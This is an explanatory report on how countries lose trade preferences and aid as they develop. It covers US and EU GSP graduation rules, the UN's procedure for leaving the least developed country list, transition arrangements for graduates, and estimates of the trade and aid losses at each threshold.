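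The regulation lets the European Commission adjust the thresholds when countries leave, to cancel out this effect. The Commission made a similar correction in 2025 to an old entry test for GSP+. The test required a country's share of beneficiary imports to stay below 7.4 per cent. Five countries had left the scheme and total imports had fallen by 17.5 per cent, so the Commission raised the limit to 9 per cent (7.4 divided by 0.825).

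### The US scheme

The United States created its Generalized System of Preferences in the Trade Act of 1974 and began applying it in 1976. The program let thousands of products from developing countries enter duty-free, but left out most clothing and many other goods that compete with American industries. The law provided for a mandatory exit, a discretionary exit and limits on single products.

A country had to leave the US scheme if the president determined that it was high-income on World Bank figures. Its exit took effect on 1 January of the second year after the determination. In 2015, President Obama determined that Seychelles, Uruguay and Venezuela were high-income, and they left the scheme on 1 January 2017. The EU has a similar rule, but the US income threshold is now more than three times as high. Brazil and Thailand, both upper-middle-income, were still US beneficiaries when the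 scheme lapsed, years after they had lost standard GSP in the EU.

The president could withdraw, suspend or limit benefits for a country below the high-income line after weighing factors listed in the statute. One was the country's level of economic development. Others concerned its conduct, including whether it opened its markets to American exporters, protected intellectual property and respected workers' rights. The law gave no weights or thresholds for these factors. Before ending a country's beneficiary status, the president had to give Congress and the country at least 60 days' notice.

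Competitive need limits applied to individual products. A country lost duty-free treatment for a product if, in one calendar year, it sold the United States more than a set value of that product or supplied at least half of all US imports of it. The value limit was $75 million in 1996 and rose by $5 million a year, to $195 million in 2020. A country that sold only $30 million of a product in 2020 would still have exceeded the share limit if total US imports of it were $55 million, because its share would have been about 55 per cent.

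These limits were narrower than EU product graduation because they applied to one tariff line rather than a whole industry. They were also more sensitive to a single year of strong exports. The second limit compared a country with every foreign supplier, including rich ones, which made it a better test of competitiveness than the EU's comparison among beneficiaries. The law exempted least developed beneficiaries and African countries in a separate US preference programme, and the president could waive the limits for other countries on national economic grounds.

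### The removals of 1989 and 2019

The best-known use of the discretionary power was on development grounds. In January 1988 the Reagan administration announced that it would remove Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan from the scheme, and it did so on 2 January 1989. It argued that their economies were advanced enough, and their exports competitive enough, that they no longer needed preferences. The four had supplied more than half of the scheme's duty-free imports.

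None of the four left under the mandatory rule. South Korea's income per person was only about a third of the level that then made exit mandatory, so a rule based only on income would have kept it in for years. All four also had large trade surpluses with the United States, which may have affected the timing. Even so, the official reason fitted the facts, and removing four very strong exporters left more of the benefit for poorer ones.

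On the same day in March 2019, the Trump administration announced that it would end tariff preferences for Turkey and India, but on different legal grounds. It ended Turkey's on 17 May because of the country's economic development, citing higher income, lower poverty and more varied exports. It ended India's on 5 June because India had not assured the United States of "equitable and reasonable access" to its markets. American dairy and medical device producers had complained about Indian trade barriers.

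Only Turkey meets the definition of graduation. India was a lower-middle-income country and the scheme's largest beneficiary, and the administration did not argue that it had become too developed for preferences. India could in principle have regained its preferences by opening its markets. Turkey lost its preferences because of its level of development, which a change in trade policy would not have reversed.

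Turkey's level of development was the legal ground for removing its preferences, but it may not fully explain the decision. In August 2018 the US administration had opened a review of Turkey's market access, after Turkey put extra duties on American goods in response to US steel and aluminium tariffs. Seven months later it announced the removal on development grounds. This ground was defensible, since Turkey was well within the upper-middle-income range and would have failed the EU's test years before. But the president could have made the same case in earlier years, and the trade dispute is a plausible explanation for why he made it in 2019.

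### The lapse

The US scheme expired on 31 December 2020, and Congress had not renewed it by the end of 2025. During those five years, importers paid normal duties on goods from about 120 previously eligible countries and territories. The lapse cost many exporters more than any graduation rule would have. The poorest beneficiaries lost the benefit along with the richest, except where they had access under another programme.

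The US scheme had lapsed before, including for two years from July 2013. Congress usually made its renewals retroactive, so importers could reclaim the duties they had paid. Refunds helped firms with enough cash to wait, but they did not restore the sales of exporters that had already lost their American customers. The EU's standard GSP and GSP+ could lapse in the same way after 31 December 2036.

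### Formula against discretion

The EU formula gives exporters much better warning than US discretion does. A firm in Manila can check the World Bank's figures each July and work out the earliest date its duties could rise. Under the US system, Turkey had about ten weeks between the announcement and its exit, and India had three months. The four Asian economies had eleven months, which suggests that discretionary exits need not be rushed, but US law did not guarantee them that long.

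The EU also judges a country's conduct separately from its need, using different procedures from the income test. It can withdraw preferences over abuses of human or labour rights, as it has done in full for Belarus and in part for Cambodia. From 2027 it can also do so when a government fails to take back its own nationals. In a GSP+ case, the Commission must publish its reasons and give the country up to three months to respond. The Commission then has three months to decide, and a withdrawal takes effect six months after that decision. US law gave one decision-maker a single list of factors that included both development and market access, which made it easier to use the threat of exit as leverage and harder to tell why a country had lost its preferences.

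The EU's approach still depends on political choices, most visibly in its list of eligible countries, which omits China and Russia. The preamble excludes former centrally planned economies that have become "powerful economies with a strong position in international trade", but the regulation sets no numerical threshold for this. Once a country is on the list, though, the Commission has little freedom over the income exit. It must apply the test in Article 4, and the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block its decision within two months.

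A formula can also miss cases that a person would catch. The Cook Islands will still receive standard GSP in 2027, although the OECD's aid committee ended their eligibility for official aid in 2020 because they had reached high income. The World Bank does not classify the Cook Islands, so the three-year count cannot begin. A formula can also remove a country too soon, because revised national accounts or a new census can start the count even when the country's exporters are no more capable than before.

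US discretion could in theory have corrected both errors. In the 1989 decision, for example, the president acted on competitiveness that income figures did not capture. The weakness of the American system was that its objective rule applied only to high-income countries. Almost every large exporter in the scheme was below the high-income threshold, where the president could remove a country for having developed or for refusing a trade concession.

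## How does a country leave the UN list of least developed countries?

A country with Everything But Arms keeps its duty-free access until three years after it leaves the LDC list, and the EU's income test does not apply to it. The UN decides when a country leaves the list, using a broader test and a longer timetable than the EU's. The country normally has to meet two of three criteria for leaving at two consecutive reviews, which the CDP holds every three years. The CDP then recommends that the country leave, and two intergovernmental bodies act on the recommendation. Even without delays, the country leaves about six and a half years after its first successful review.

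### The three criteria

The UN Committee for Development Policy (CDP) defines least developed countries (LDCs) as low-income countries that face severe structural impediments to sustainable development. It measures income by gross national income (GNI) per capita, converted by the Atlas method and averaged over three years, which it confirmed before its latest review (CDP, 2023). It measures the impediments with two indices, one for human assets and one for economic and environmental vulnerability. For each index, the CDP converts the indicators to a common scale and combines them. A high score is good on the human assets index but bad on the vulnerability index.

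The indicators in this table come from the UN Committee for Development Policy's *Handbook on the Least Developed Country Category* (2024). The thresholds are from the 2024 review, as given in the UN's *Graduation from the LDC category* and its page on joining the category.

| Criterion | What goes into it | To join | To leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNI per capita | Three-year average | $1,088 or below | $1,306 or above |
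| Human assets index | Under-five mortality; stunting; maternal mortality; adult literacy; completion of lower secondary school; gender parity in completing it | 60 or below | 66 or above |
| Economic and environmental vulnerability index | Share of farming, forestry and fishing in GDP; remoteness and lack of a coast; concentration of goods exports; instability of exports; instability of farm output; victims of disasters; share of people on low-lying coasts; share of people in drylands | 36 or above | 32 or below |

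The CDP bases the income thresholds on the World Bank's low-income line, so they change over time. When it assessed Bangladesh in 2026, it used an exit threshold of $1,346, according to LightCastle Partners' *Bangladesh’s LDC Graduation* (2026). The thresholds for the two indices were the same as in 2024. The next full review is in 2027.

### Two criteria out of three

A country needs to meet only two of the three criteria, so it can leave while it is still poor if it has overcome both low human assets and high vulnerability. It can also stay on the list after its income has risen if both problems remain. In April 2024 the World Bank classed 20 of the 45 LDCs as lower-middle-income and one as upper-middle-income.

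Solomon Islands qualified on income and human assets at two consecutive reviews. Its economic resilience is still weak, according to Dayant, an economist who has worked at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. A stricter rule could have required it to pass on vulnerability as well. But a government can do little about several of the vulnerability indicators, such as remoteness or the share of people who live in drylands. Under such a rule, some countries might never leave the list, however rich and well educated their people became. Under the present rule, however, a country can lose support while the problem that justified part of it remains.

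A country can qualify on income alone if its GNI per capita is at least three times the normal exit threshold, which came to $3,918 at the 2024 review, and the CDP expects that level to last. The CDP reasons that such a country can pay to deal with its own weaknesses. Of the countries that have qualified this way, most have been oil exporters. Before 2024, twice the threshold was enough. Bangladesh's income would have met the old requirement but not the new one. The CDP put it at $2,921 in 2026, more than twice the $1,346 threshold but well short of three times. Bangladesh was still eligible because it also passed on human assets and vulnerability.

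### Why leaving is harder than joining

According to the UN, the exit threshold is 20 per cent above the entry threshold for income and 10 per cent above it for human assets. For vulnerability, where lower is better, the exit threshold is about a tenth below the entry threshold. The CDP keeps these gaps so that short-term changes do not move countries on and off the list.

If the list had a single income threshold of $1,200, a country whose average income moved between $1,150 and $1,250 from one review to the next would qualify, on income, to join at one review and to leave at the next. Under the actual thresholds of $1,088 to join and $1,306 to leave, its income would not qualify it to do either.

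This stability makes the list less fair. If two countries had the same income of $1,200 and the same scores between the entry and exit thresholds on both indices, but only one was already an LDC, that country would keep its status and the other could not join. The unfairness seems worth accepting, since exporters and donors could not plan around a list that changed with every small movement in the data.

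The procedures for joining and leaving also differ. To join, a country has to meet all three criteria at a single review, and its membership starts as soon as the UN approves it. Joining also requires the government's consent. Zimbabwe refused five times between 2006 and 2018, and Ghana and Papua New Guinea have also objected to being listed. A country can be removed from the list without its government's consent.

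### From recommendation to exit

The UN Secretary-General nominates the CDP's 24 members as individuals rather than as representatives of governments. When they find that a country has passed for the first time, they notify its government. Over the next three years, UNCTAD studies the country's vulnerabilities, including any that the index misses, such as dependence on tourism. The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs estimates what the country would lose by leaving the list. The government can comment on both studies.

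If the country passes again at the next review, the CDP considers these studies, the government's views and a set of extra indicators that have no thresholds. It can recommend exit or defer its decision for three years. *Reviewing the framework for graduation from the least developed country category* (UN Committee for Development Policy, 2025) describes a narrower approach to deferral that the committee adopted in 2025. The committee now recommends exit unless it finds a significant risk that the country will soon stop meeting the test, and it normally considers deferral only if the government asks for it in writing. A large loss of benefits is therefore not a sufficient reason to defer. The government would have to show that the loss, or something else, threatened the progress that made the country eligible.

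The recommendation goes to the Economic and Social Council, which usually endorses it in June or July. If the Council's members cannot agree, they postpone the decision, and one recommendation has been waiting for more than a decade. After an endorsement, the General Assembly passes a resolution that "takes note" of the recommendation and sets the date on which the country leaves the list.

The standard preparatory period is three years, during which the government is supposed to plan for the loss of its benefits and negotiate with donors and trading partners over how quickly they will withdraw them. The CDP has consistently found that countries need five years for this. It now normally says so in its recommendations, and it has asked the General Assembly to make five years the standard. The Assembly can also extend the period after it has begun, as it did for Solomon Islands.

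The CDP monitors countries during the preparatory period and after they leave, but this worked badly at first. By 2021 it had invited countries to report 33 times and received only seven reports. Governments had little reason to reply, because neither extra support nor an extension of the preparatory period depended on the results. The CDP has since started to link its monitoring to both.

### The shortest time to exit

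Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda passed the test for the first time in March 2024, according to the UN Committee for Development Policy's *Report on the twenty-sixth session* (2024). If they pass again and nobody delays the process, the earliest dates are:

- **Early 2027:** second pass, and a recommendation from the CDP
- **June or July 2027:** endorsement by the Economic and Social Council
- **September 2027:** resolution of the General Assembly
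- **September 2030:** exit after three years of preparation

The shortest time from first passing to leaving is therefore about six and a half years. The UN's timetable shows six, because it counts in whole years and leaves out the months between the second review and the resolution. With the five-year preparatory period that the CDP now prefers, the three countries would leave in September 2032 at the earliest, eight and a half years after they first passed.

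The delay is even longer if it is counted from when a country's economy crosses the threshold. The 2024 review used average income for 2020 to 2022, and a country whose figures improve just after a review waits up to three years for the next one. By comparison, a country can lose standard GSP in the EU three and a half years after the World Bank first classes it as upper-middle-income.

### The nine graduates

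Laos left the list on 24 November 2026, when Bangladesh had also been due to leave. Members of the World Trade Organization met six days later and congratulated Laos on becoming the ninth country to graduate, the WTO (2026) reported.

| Year of exit | Country | Criteria passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Botswana | Assessed on older criteria |
| 2007 | Cabo Verde | Income and human assets |
| 2011 | Maldives | Income and human assets |
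| 2014 | Samoa | Income and human assets |
| 2017 | Equatorial Guinea | Income alone |
| 2020 | Vanuatu | Income and human assets |
| 2023 | Bhutan | Income and human assets |
| 2024 | São Tomé and Príncipe | Income and human assets |
| 2026 | Laos | All three |

When Botswana left, the criteria were GDP per capita, a quality-of-life index and an economic diversification index. The entries for later graduates refer to the results on which the CDP based its recommendation.

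Laos had passed all three criteria by February 2021 and has met them ever since, according to an article by its deputy foreign minister and the UN's coordinator in the country, quoted in Xinhua's *Laos graduates from LDC status after decades of development progress* (2026). A country must pass at two consecutive reviews, so Laos first passed in 2018. The General Assembly gave it five years to prepare, so it left the list more than eight years after first passing.

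Of the eight countries that have left since 2007, only Laos had met the vulnerability criterion when the CDP recommended its exit. Five of the others are small island states. Because of the World Bank's small-economy exception, a small island state can be too developed for the UN list and still qualify for IDA's concessional loans.

Graduation has also been rare. The UN has put 53 countries on the list since 1971, and only about one in six has graduated.

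### Who is next?

Solomon Islands is scheduled to leave next, on 13 December 2027. Bangladesh, Cambodia and Senegal are due to follow in 2029. Nepal had been due to leave on the same day as Laos but is still on the list.

The WTO counts 13 of the remaining 43 LDCs as on the path to graduation, but they are at very different stages. Besides the five just named, the CDP has recommended Djibouti, Kiribati and Tuvalu for graduation, but these three had no exit date as of 2025. Comoros and Myanmar have passed at least twice, but the CDP has deferred its decision on them until 2027. Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda have passed only once.

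### How other bodies use the list

In 2022, more than $70 billion of goods entered foreign markets under preferences reserved for LDCs, according to the UN Committee for Development Policy. The EU imported $37.3 billion of this, followed by India with $6.7 billion and the United Kingdom with $6.1 billion. Japan, China and Canada also run such schemes.

The WTO also gives LDCs more freedom in how they apply its rules, and some regional trade agreements offer them deeper tariff cuts. A dedicated fund helps them adapt to climate change. The UN system caps or discounts their budget contributions and helps pay for their travel to meetings.

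Most of these bodies accept the UN's list instead of assessing each country themselves. This saves them work and makes it harder for an importer to drop an LDC over a trade dispute. But it also means one General Assembly resolution puts many benefits at risk, including some that have little to do with the UN's criteria. For example, no criterion directly measures whether a country's garment factories could compete if they had to pay full duties.

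The same decision can therefore cause far greater losses for one country than for another. About 73 per cent of Bangladesh's goods exports enter major markets duty-free under preferences, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Bangladesh's LDC Graduation* (2026). Before São Tomé and Príncipe left the list, it concluded that its losses would be negligible and considered whether it needed a separate transition plan.

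A country can keep some concessional support after leaving the list. IDA applies its own tests, and Cabo Verde was still an IDA blend country more than a decade after it stopped being an LDC. Donors and importers set their own timetables for ending the other benefits, although the General Assembly asks them to do so gradually.

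## How do transition arrangements soften the exit?

Laos left the LDC list on 24 November 2026, but its exporters can keep selling to the EU duty-free until late 2029. Most transition arrangements similarly delay the loss of a benefit without reducing it. Others replace the benefit with a weaker one, provide finance for a few years, or help the government plan. Countries have used several of these arrangements, but there is little evidence on how much they help.

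### Benefits that continue after exit

The EU's *Regulation on applying a generalised scheme of tariff preferences* (2026) keeps a country in EBA for three years after it leaves the UN list. The country does not have to apply or show that it needs the time. In April 2026 EEAS counted 46 EBA beneficiaries under the new rules, when the UN list had 44 members, presumably because recent graduates were still included.

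Bangladesh is now due to leave the list in November 2029, so it would keep EBA until November 2032, giving firms three years to adjust. If it then moved to standard GSP, the duty on a garment with a normal tariff of 12 per cent would rise from zero to 9.6 per cent. The regulation applies the whole increase at once, although the EU could have phased it in, for example by 3.2 percentage points a year.

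Smaller programmes set their own timetables. The Standards and Trade Development Facility pays for projects on food safety and on animal and plant health, and asks recipients to contribute a share of the grant they request. According to the United Nations' *Special treatment regarding obligations and flexibilities under WTO rules*, the minimum is 10 per cent for LDCs, 20 per cent for lower-middle-income countries and 60 per cent for upper-middle-income countries. Since 2022, countries have kept the 10 per cent rate for three years after graduating from the LDC category. During that period, a lower-middle-income graduate must contribute at least $50,000 on a $500,000 grant, instead of $100,000.

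The Enhanced Integrated Framework, an aid programme that helps LDCs trade, can support a country for up to five years after graduation. The WTO reported that the programme is helping rural textile and handicraft producers in Laos win repeat orders.

### What WTO members have agreed

Since 2020, LDCs have been asking the WTO for a general transition mechanism, which would spare each graduate from negotiating separately with every importer. They have obtained only part of it.

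In October 2023 the WTO's General Council adopted a decision that "encourages" importers that remove a graduate from their duty-free programmes to give it a smooth and sustainable transition period, according to the United Nations' *WTO video* (2023). The decision did not set a length for that period. Importers could also ignore the encouragement, so The Daily Star's *LDC graduation* overstated the result when it reported that Bangladesh would now keep duty-free access beyond its exit.

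Ministers agreed on firmer commitments in Abu Dhabi on 2 March 2024. Their decision lets graduates keep two benefits for three years (WTO, 2024). The first is special procedures for trade disputes, under which other members should show restraint in bringing cases against LDCs. The second is the WTO's technical assistance for LDCs, although current LDCs have priority. Ministers left the remaining requests to a committee, which was to make any recommendations by December 2024.

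| Benefit for LDCs under WTO rules | After a country leaves the list |
|---|---|
| Special dispute procedures | Continue for three years |
| LDC technical assistance | Continues for three years, with lower priority |
| Duty-free access to other members' markets | Each importer decides |
| Exemption from most intellectual property rules, until July 2034 | No agreed transition |
| Exemption from protecting drug patents, until January 2033 | No agreed transition |
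| Exemption from the ban on export subsidies | No agreed transition |

Graduates also keep the flexibilities the WTO gives all developing countries. But the missing transitions matter to a country like Bangladesh, whose drug makers can produce medicines under patent elsewhere. If Bangladesh graduates in November 2029 without a new decision, it will lose the drug patent exemption about three years early and the broader exemption more than four years early.

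Members tried again at their ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026 and failed. IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes*, an analysis by a sustainable development think tank, blames disagreement over digital trade for blocking the larger decisions, including extended special treatment for graduates. The main dispute, over how long to keep a ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, had little to do with LDCs. Another obstacle was the lack of consensus on the graduation proposal itself, which the EU (2026) had noted two weeks before the conference.

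The United States has objected to the principle of a general extension. TWN, the news service of the advocacy group Third World Network, cited unnamed participants as saying that US officials saw no evidence for one and preferred to decide case by case. This position has some merit because losses vary widely. São Tomé and Príncipe expected almost none, while about 73 per cent of Bangladesh's goods exports depend on preferences. But case-by-case decisions give importers more bargaining power, and exporters cannot plan around them.

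The LDCs brought the matter back to the General Council in July 2026. China supported their draft decision (China's Mission to the WTO, *Interventions by Ambassador LI Yongjie at the General Council Meeting*, 2026). The EU (2026) said it would keep negotiating but opposed a hard deadline of October 2026. When members met on 30 November, six days after Laos had left the LDC list, the WTO still cited only the 2023 and 2024 decisions.

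### GSP+ as a middle tier

GSP+ can replace much of what a country loses when EBA ends. A garment exporter that moves from EBA to GSP+ still pays no duty. But until the recent reform, the former LDC that most needed GSP+ could not have qualified for it.

The old GSP+ vulnerability test required a country to have a narrow range of exports and to supply only a small share of the EU's imports from beneficiary countries. Bangladesh depends heavily on garments, the kind of weakness GSP+ is meant to address, but it exports too many to have stayed under the share limit. Under the test, a large poor country counted as less vulnerable than a small one, even if both relied on a single industry.

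GSP Hub's *A new GSP framework*, a guide to the EU scheme, explains that the European Commission proposed in 2021 to remove the import-share condition for GSP+. The Commission expected that losing EBA would substantially reduce Bangladesh's trade and cause a serious shock to its GDP, and that GSP+ could reduce both effects. The final regulation defines vulnerability as a lack of diversification, and its preamble says the EU eased the test so that more former LDCs could qualify.

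A country that passes the vulnerability test must also ratify all 32 conventions, and the Commission must not have found a serious failure to carry out any of them. The previous list had 27. The additions cover disability rights, children in armed conflict, labour inspection, organised crime, and consultation between governments, employers and workers. The Paris Agreement also replaces the Kyoto Protocol on the list.

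The applicant must then submit a plan of action that sets priorities and indicative dates, names the responsible institutions where relevant, and draws on the latest findings of the bodies that monitor each convention. The EU publishes the plan once the country has joined. The Commission then reviews progress in three-year cycles, with at least one visit in each. If the Commission doubts that a country is keeping its commitments, the country must prove that it is.

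The EU accepts applications from any country already in one of its three arrangements, so Bangladesh could apply for GSP+ while it still has EBA. Applying early would be wise, because the regulation leaves the deadlines for handling applications to later rules. If GSP+ did not start before EBA ended, Bangladesh would fall back on standard GSP. It might then lose even the standard preference on clothing, because its clothing sales could exceed the 37 per cent threshold for product graduation.

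GSP+ is also narrower and less secure than EBA. It covers about two-thirds of product lines and expires at the end of 2036, so Bangladesh would have it for only about four years unless the EU renews it. A country that leaves EBA loses its exemption from automatic safeguards on textiles and clothing, which restore normal duties when imports grow too large. The 2021 proposal exempted countries that supplied less than 6 per cent of the EU's imports of the products concerned, but Bangladesh's share of clothing imports is well above that.

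Cabo Verde, a former LDC, has used this route. It left the UN list in 2007 and is now one of the eight GSP+ countries. However, it may lose GSP+ in 2029 because its income has risen. A former LDC that had been upper-middle-income for three years could not enter GSP+.

### Temporary finance

Countries that graduate from IDA face higher borrowing costs, so IDA has sometimes kept lending to them for one more funding round. India received this support from 2014 to 2017, in smaller amounts and on harder terms than before. Bolivia, Sri Lanka and Viet Nam received transitional support for three years after they graduated in 2017. Unlike the EBA continuation, such support reduces the benefit before it ends. But the support was exceptional, so a government preparing to graduate cannot count on it.

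Transitional support did not protect every graduate from crisis. Sri Lanka received a few years of extra finance but still fell into a debt crisis, and it was eligible for IDA again by December 2022, about two and a half years after the support ended. The crisis might have come sooner without the support.

Mathiasen and colleagues proposed a more permanent solution in July 2026. IBRD would offer selected lower-middle-income countries a semi-concessional loan, cheaper than its ordinary loans but more expensive than IDA's. Its grant element would be about 19 per cent, compared with 30 per cent on IDA's blend terms and at most 6 per cent for an IBRD loan to a recent graduate. Borrowing costs would therefore rise in two steps of roughly similar size instead of one large one.

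The proposal would add $9–11 billion a year to IBRD's balance sheet, an increase of about 25 per cent. Its annual cost of roughly $1 billion would come out of IBRD's profits, which the paper expects to exceed $3 billion a year by 2030. IBRD also uses its profits to support IDA, which received just over a third of them in the 2025 fiscal year. Subsidising loans to better-off countries could therefore leave less for the poorest. But gap and blend countries take up so much of IDA's lending that moving some of them to IBRD could free more money than the subsidy costs. The World Bank has not adopted the proposal, and its effect on countries' willingness to graduate is unknown.

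### Planning and monitoring

The UN General Assembly asks every country leaving the LDC list to write a smooth transition strategy during its preparatory period. The strategy identifies the benefits the country will lose and sets out how the government, donors and trading partners will respond to each loss. A garment-exporting country's strategy might include ratifying the GSP+ conventions and starting trade talks with importers outside the EU. The government leads the process because it has to reconcile the strategy with its budget and other development policies.

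The CDP monitors the country every year for the first three years after exit, and less often after that. If the economy weakens, the committee can draw attention to the problem, but it has no money to offer and cannot restore a tariff preference. These limits help explain why so few governments answered its early requests for reports.

EU monitoring of GSP+ countries gives governments a stronger reason to cooperate than CDP monitoring does, since a country that refuses can lose its zero duties. The CDP checks whether a graduate's development is holding up, while the EU mainly checks whether a country is carrying out the conventions, so a country could satisfy the EU and still be losing factories.

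### Do these arrangements work?

Most of the evidence shows that countries have used the transition arrangements, not that the arrangements helped. Cabo Verde moved to GSP+, for example, but measuring the effect would require estimating what its exports and investment would have been without GSP+. Comparing graduates is hard because there are only nine, and five of them are small island states with unusual economies. None has been a garment exporter on the scale of Bangladesh. A smooth exit by a country that had little to lose is almost no evidence of what the transition period achieved.

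The European Commission must report by 1 January 2033 on how the new scheme is working, with special attention to countries that graduate from EBA. On current dates, Bangladesh's continued access would have ended less than six weeks earlier, too late for the report to measure the effect of losing it. Laos should provide better evidence, since its access ends about three years before the report is due.

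Critics of long transitions argue that they only postpone preparation. A garment firm that pays no duty until 2032 has little reason to spend money in 2027 on becoming competitive without preferences, and a minister can leave difficult trade talks to a successor. If both expect another extension, they may do little to prepare in the final years either. Laos had five years between the General Assembly's decision and its exit, and the EBA continuation adds three more. If a government has done nothing to prepare in that time, a further extension would probably not help.

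However, some preparation takes years, such as negotiating a trade agreement or building a labour inspectorate. Removing benefits sooner would pressure governments, but it would also hurt firms and workers who have no control over trade negotiations.

The objection is strongest against the EBA continuation, because the EU asks for nothing in return for the extra three years. It is weaker against GSP+, which requires a country to ratify the conventions and write a plan before it enters. The EU could ask a graduate to publish a similar plan when the EBA continuation starts, without making access depend on the results. Exporters and their customers would then have three years' notice if the government was not preparing.

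## What happens after a country crosses a threshold?

A tariff preference usually ends on a single date for every exporter in a country, whereas aid falls over several years as the World Bank and then other donors reduce what they give. Economists have tried to measure both losses, and their estimates for trade alone range from under 2 per cent of the affected exports to more than a quarter.

### A garment at the cliff

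A cliff is the sudden loss of a whole benefit when a country crosses a threshold. Clothing is a good example because the EU's normal duty on most garments is 12 per cent, which is high by European standards.

Suppose a factory in a least developed country sells shirts to a European retailer for €10 each. A shirt costs €9.50 to make and ship, so the factory earns 50 cents, a margin of 5 per cent. The retailer can get similar shirts elsewhere for €10 including duty and will not pay more. Once a duty applies, the factory must cut its price so that price and duty together come to €10.

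| EU arrangement | Duty | Price the factory can charge | Profit per shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBA or GSP+ | 0% | €10.00 | €0.50 |
| Standard GSP | 9.6% | €9.12 | −€0.38 |
| No preference | 12% | €8.93 | −€0.57 |

A duty of less than 10 per cent turns a profitable order into a loss. To restore its 5 per cent margin under standard GSP, the factory would have to make the shirt for €8.67, about 9 per cent less than it spends now. The retailer might share the cost if it had trouble finding another supplier. But even if the factory gave up its whole profit and charged €9.50, the shirt would cost the retailer €10.41.

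Phasing the duty in over three years would give the factory only one more profitable year in which to cut costs or find other customers. It would still earn 19 cents a shirt in the first year, when the duty is 3.2 per cent, but would lose 10 cents a shirt in the second, when the duty rises to 6.4 per cent.

The example assumes that the European price stays at €10, which is realistic for a small exporter. If a supplier as large as Bangladesh lost its preference, European prices would probably rise somewhat, because rivals could not replace all of its shirts at once.

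### Aid after the IDA cut-off

Aid falls sharply after a country crosses IDA's income cut-off, even though the country stays eligible for IDA's loans, often for decades. *The Effect of Aid on Growth* (Galiani, Knack and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 countries whose income per head rose above the cut-off between 1987 and 2010, grouping the years into eight three-year periods that roughly match IDA's funding rounds. After a country crossed, IDA's aid fell by about 92 per cent on average as a share of GNI, and aid from all donors fell by about 59 per cent.

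These figures come from a regression, which compares each country with its own past and adjusts for its income, its population and conditions common to all countries in each period. The raw average for aid fell much less, from 8.5 per cent of GNI in the periods up to and including the crossing to 7.4 per cent afterwards. One reason for the difference is that the regression works with proportional changes, so a country that received little aid and lost most of it counts as much as a heavily aided one. The 59 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how much aid any particular country lost.

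The estimate for IDA also covers an earlier period. Mathiasen and colleagues found that a large share of IDA money has gone to gap and blend countries in recent years, which is hard to reconcile with IDA almost ending its lending to countries above the cut-off. A country that crosses today may well keep more of its IDA money than the countries in the sample did.

### Why other donors followed

IDA supplied only about 9 per cent of these countries' aid. If it had stopped lending altogether and no other donor had reacted, total aid would have fallen by roughly a tenth, so most of the decline must have come from other donors.

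*Interactions among donors' aid allocations*, by Knack, Xu and Zou, tested whether other donors filled the gap left by IDA or followed its signal, and found that the signal had the stronger effect. Donors treated IDA's threshold as information about where aid was most needed. The African and Asian development banks formally use the IDA cut-off in their own eligibility rules. The cut-off also gives governments with limited aid budgets a convenient reason to move money to poorer countries.

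Galiani and colleagues found statistically significant aid cuts by members of the OECD's Development Assistance Committee, which includes most Western donors and Japan, and by multilateral agencies other than IDA. The fall in aid from other governments was not statistically significant. China does not report most of its aid to the OECD, so the measured fall in total aid may overstate the real one, particularly in later years.

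The World Bank introduced the cut-off to ration one fund, and nobody decided that a country at that income should lose more than half of its aid. The loss seems to have happened because many donors responded separately to the same number.

### From less aid to slower growth

It is hard to tell whether losing aid slows growth, because donors often send more money to countries in trouble. Aid and slow growth can then appear together even if the aid is helping. Galiani and colleagues address this by using whether a country has crossed the IDA cut-off as an instrumental variable, which is something that changes aid but should affect growth only through aid.

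The method has two steps. In simplified form:

Step 1: log(aid ÷ GNI) in period *s*−1 = *a* × (crossed by period *s*−2) + controls

Step 2: growth in period *s* = *b* × (log aid ÷ GNI predicted by step 1) + controls

The controls are income, population, and a separate constant for each country and each period. There are gaps between periods because IDA usually waits until a country has been above the line for three years before it lends less, and aid then takes time to affect the economy.

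Under the preferred estimate of *b*, a 1 per cent rise in the ratio of aid to GNI adds 0.031 percentage points to annual growth per head. Aid averaged 9 per cent of GNI when countries crossed the threshold, so an extra percentage point of GNI in aid is an increase of about 11 per cent and adds roughly 0.35 percentage points to growth.

Overall, crossing the cut-off lowered annual growth by about 2.4 percentage points, a very large effect in a sample whose average growth was 2.9 per cent. The countries still grew faster on average after crossing than before, because developing countries in general did better in the later part of the period. The claim is that they would have grown even faster if they had kept their aid.

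Investment is the most likely channel. An extra percentage point of aid was associated with an increase in investment of 0.54 percentage points of GDP. If the capital stock is worth about two years of output, that much investment would raise growth by about 0.27 points, which is most of the 0.35 points of growth to be explained. But the investment estimate is imprecise and in most versions not statistically significant, so the calculation shows only that the explanation is plausible.

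The estimate of 0.35 is also higher than the 0.12 to 0.14 that simpler methods give from the same data without the instrument. Galiani and colleagues attribute much of the difference to errors in the aid figures, which pull a simple estimate towards zero. In support, they show that the simple estimate rises by more than half when they use only the years around a crossing, when real changes in aid were large compared with the errors. They concede that it would also rise if aid had a larger effect near the threshold.

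The study is limited as evidence about graduation for two reasons. It measures growth over a few years, so it doesn't show whether aid helps a country in the long run. Also, losing aid may do more harm than gaining it does good, because a government has to abandon or refinance projects it has already begun. If so, withdrawing aid more slowly would do less harm.

### Is the cut-off a fair test?

The method works only if crossing the cut-off is unrelated to later growth except through aid. This may not hold. Countries cross because their incomes have risen, sometimes in a boom, and when a boom ends after the crossing, growth would slow even if donors changed nothing.

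Galiani and colleagues addressed this problem in two ways. First, they added each country's growth in the previous one and two periods to the regression, which should absorb a temporary boom. The estimate stayed much the same. Second, they replaced the real crossing dates with dates predicted from a weighted combination of other developing countries whose incomes had followed a similar path. A boom in Ghana, say, has little influence on a date predicted from other countries' incomes. With these dates, the estimated effect of aid was slightly larger, but the dates predicted changes in aid less well and fell in the wrong period for 10 of the 35 countries.

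A further check used a false threshold at half the real one. Crossing it had no significant effect on aid, so aid does not appear to drop whenever a poor country gets richer. Incomes also did not bunch just below the real threshold, as they would have if many governments had understated them to keep their aid.

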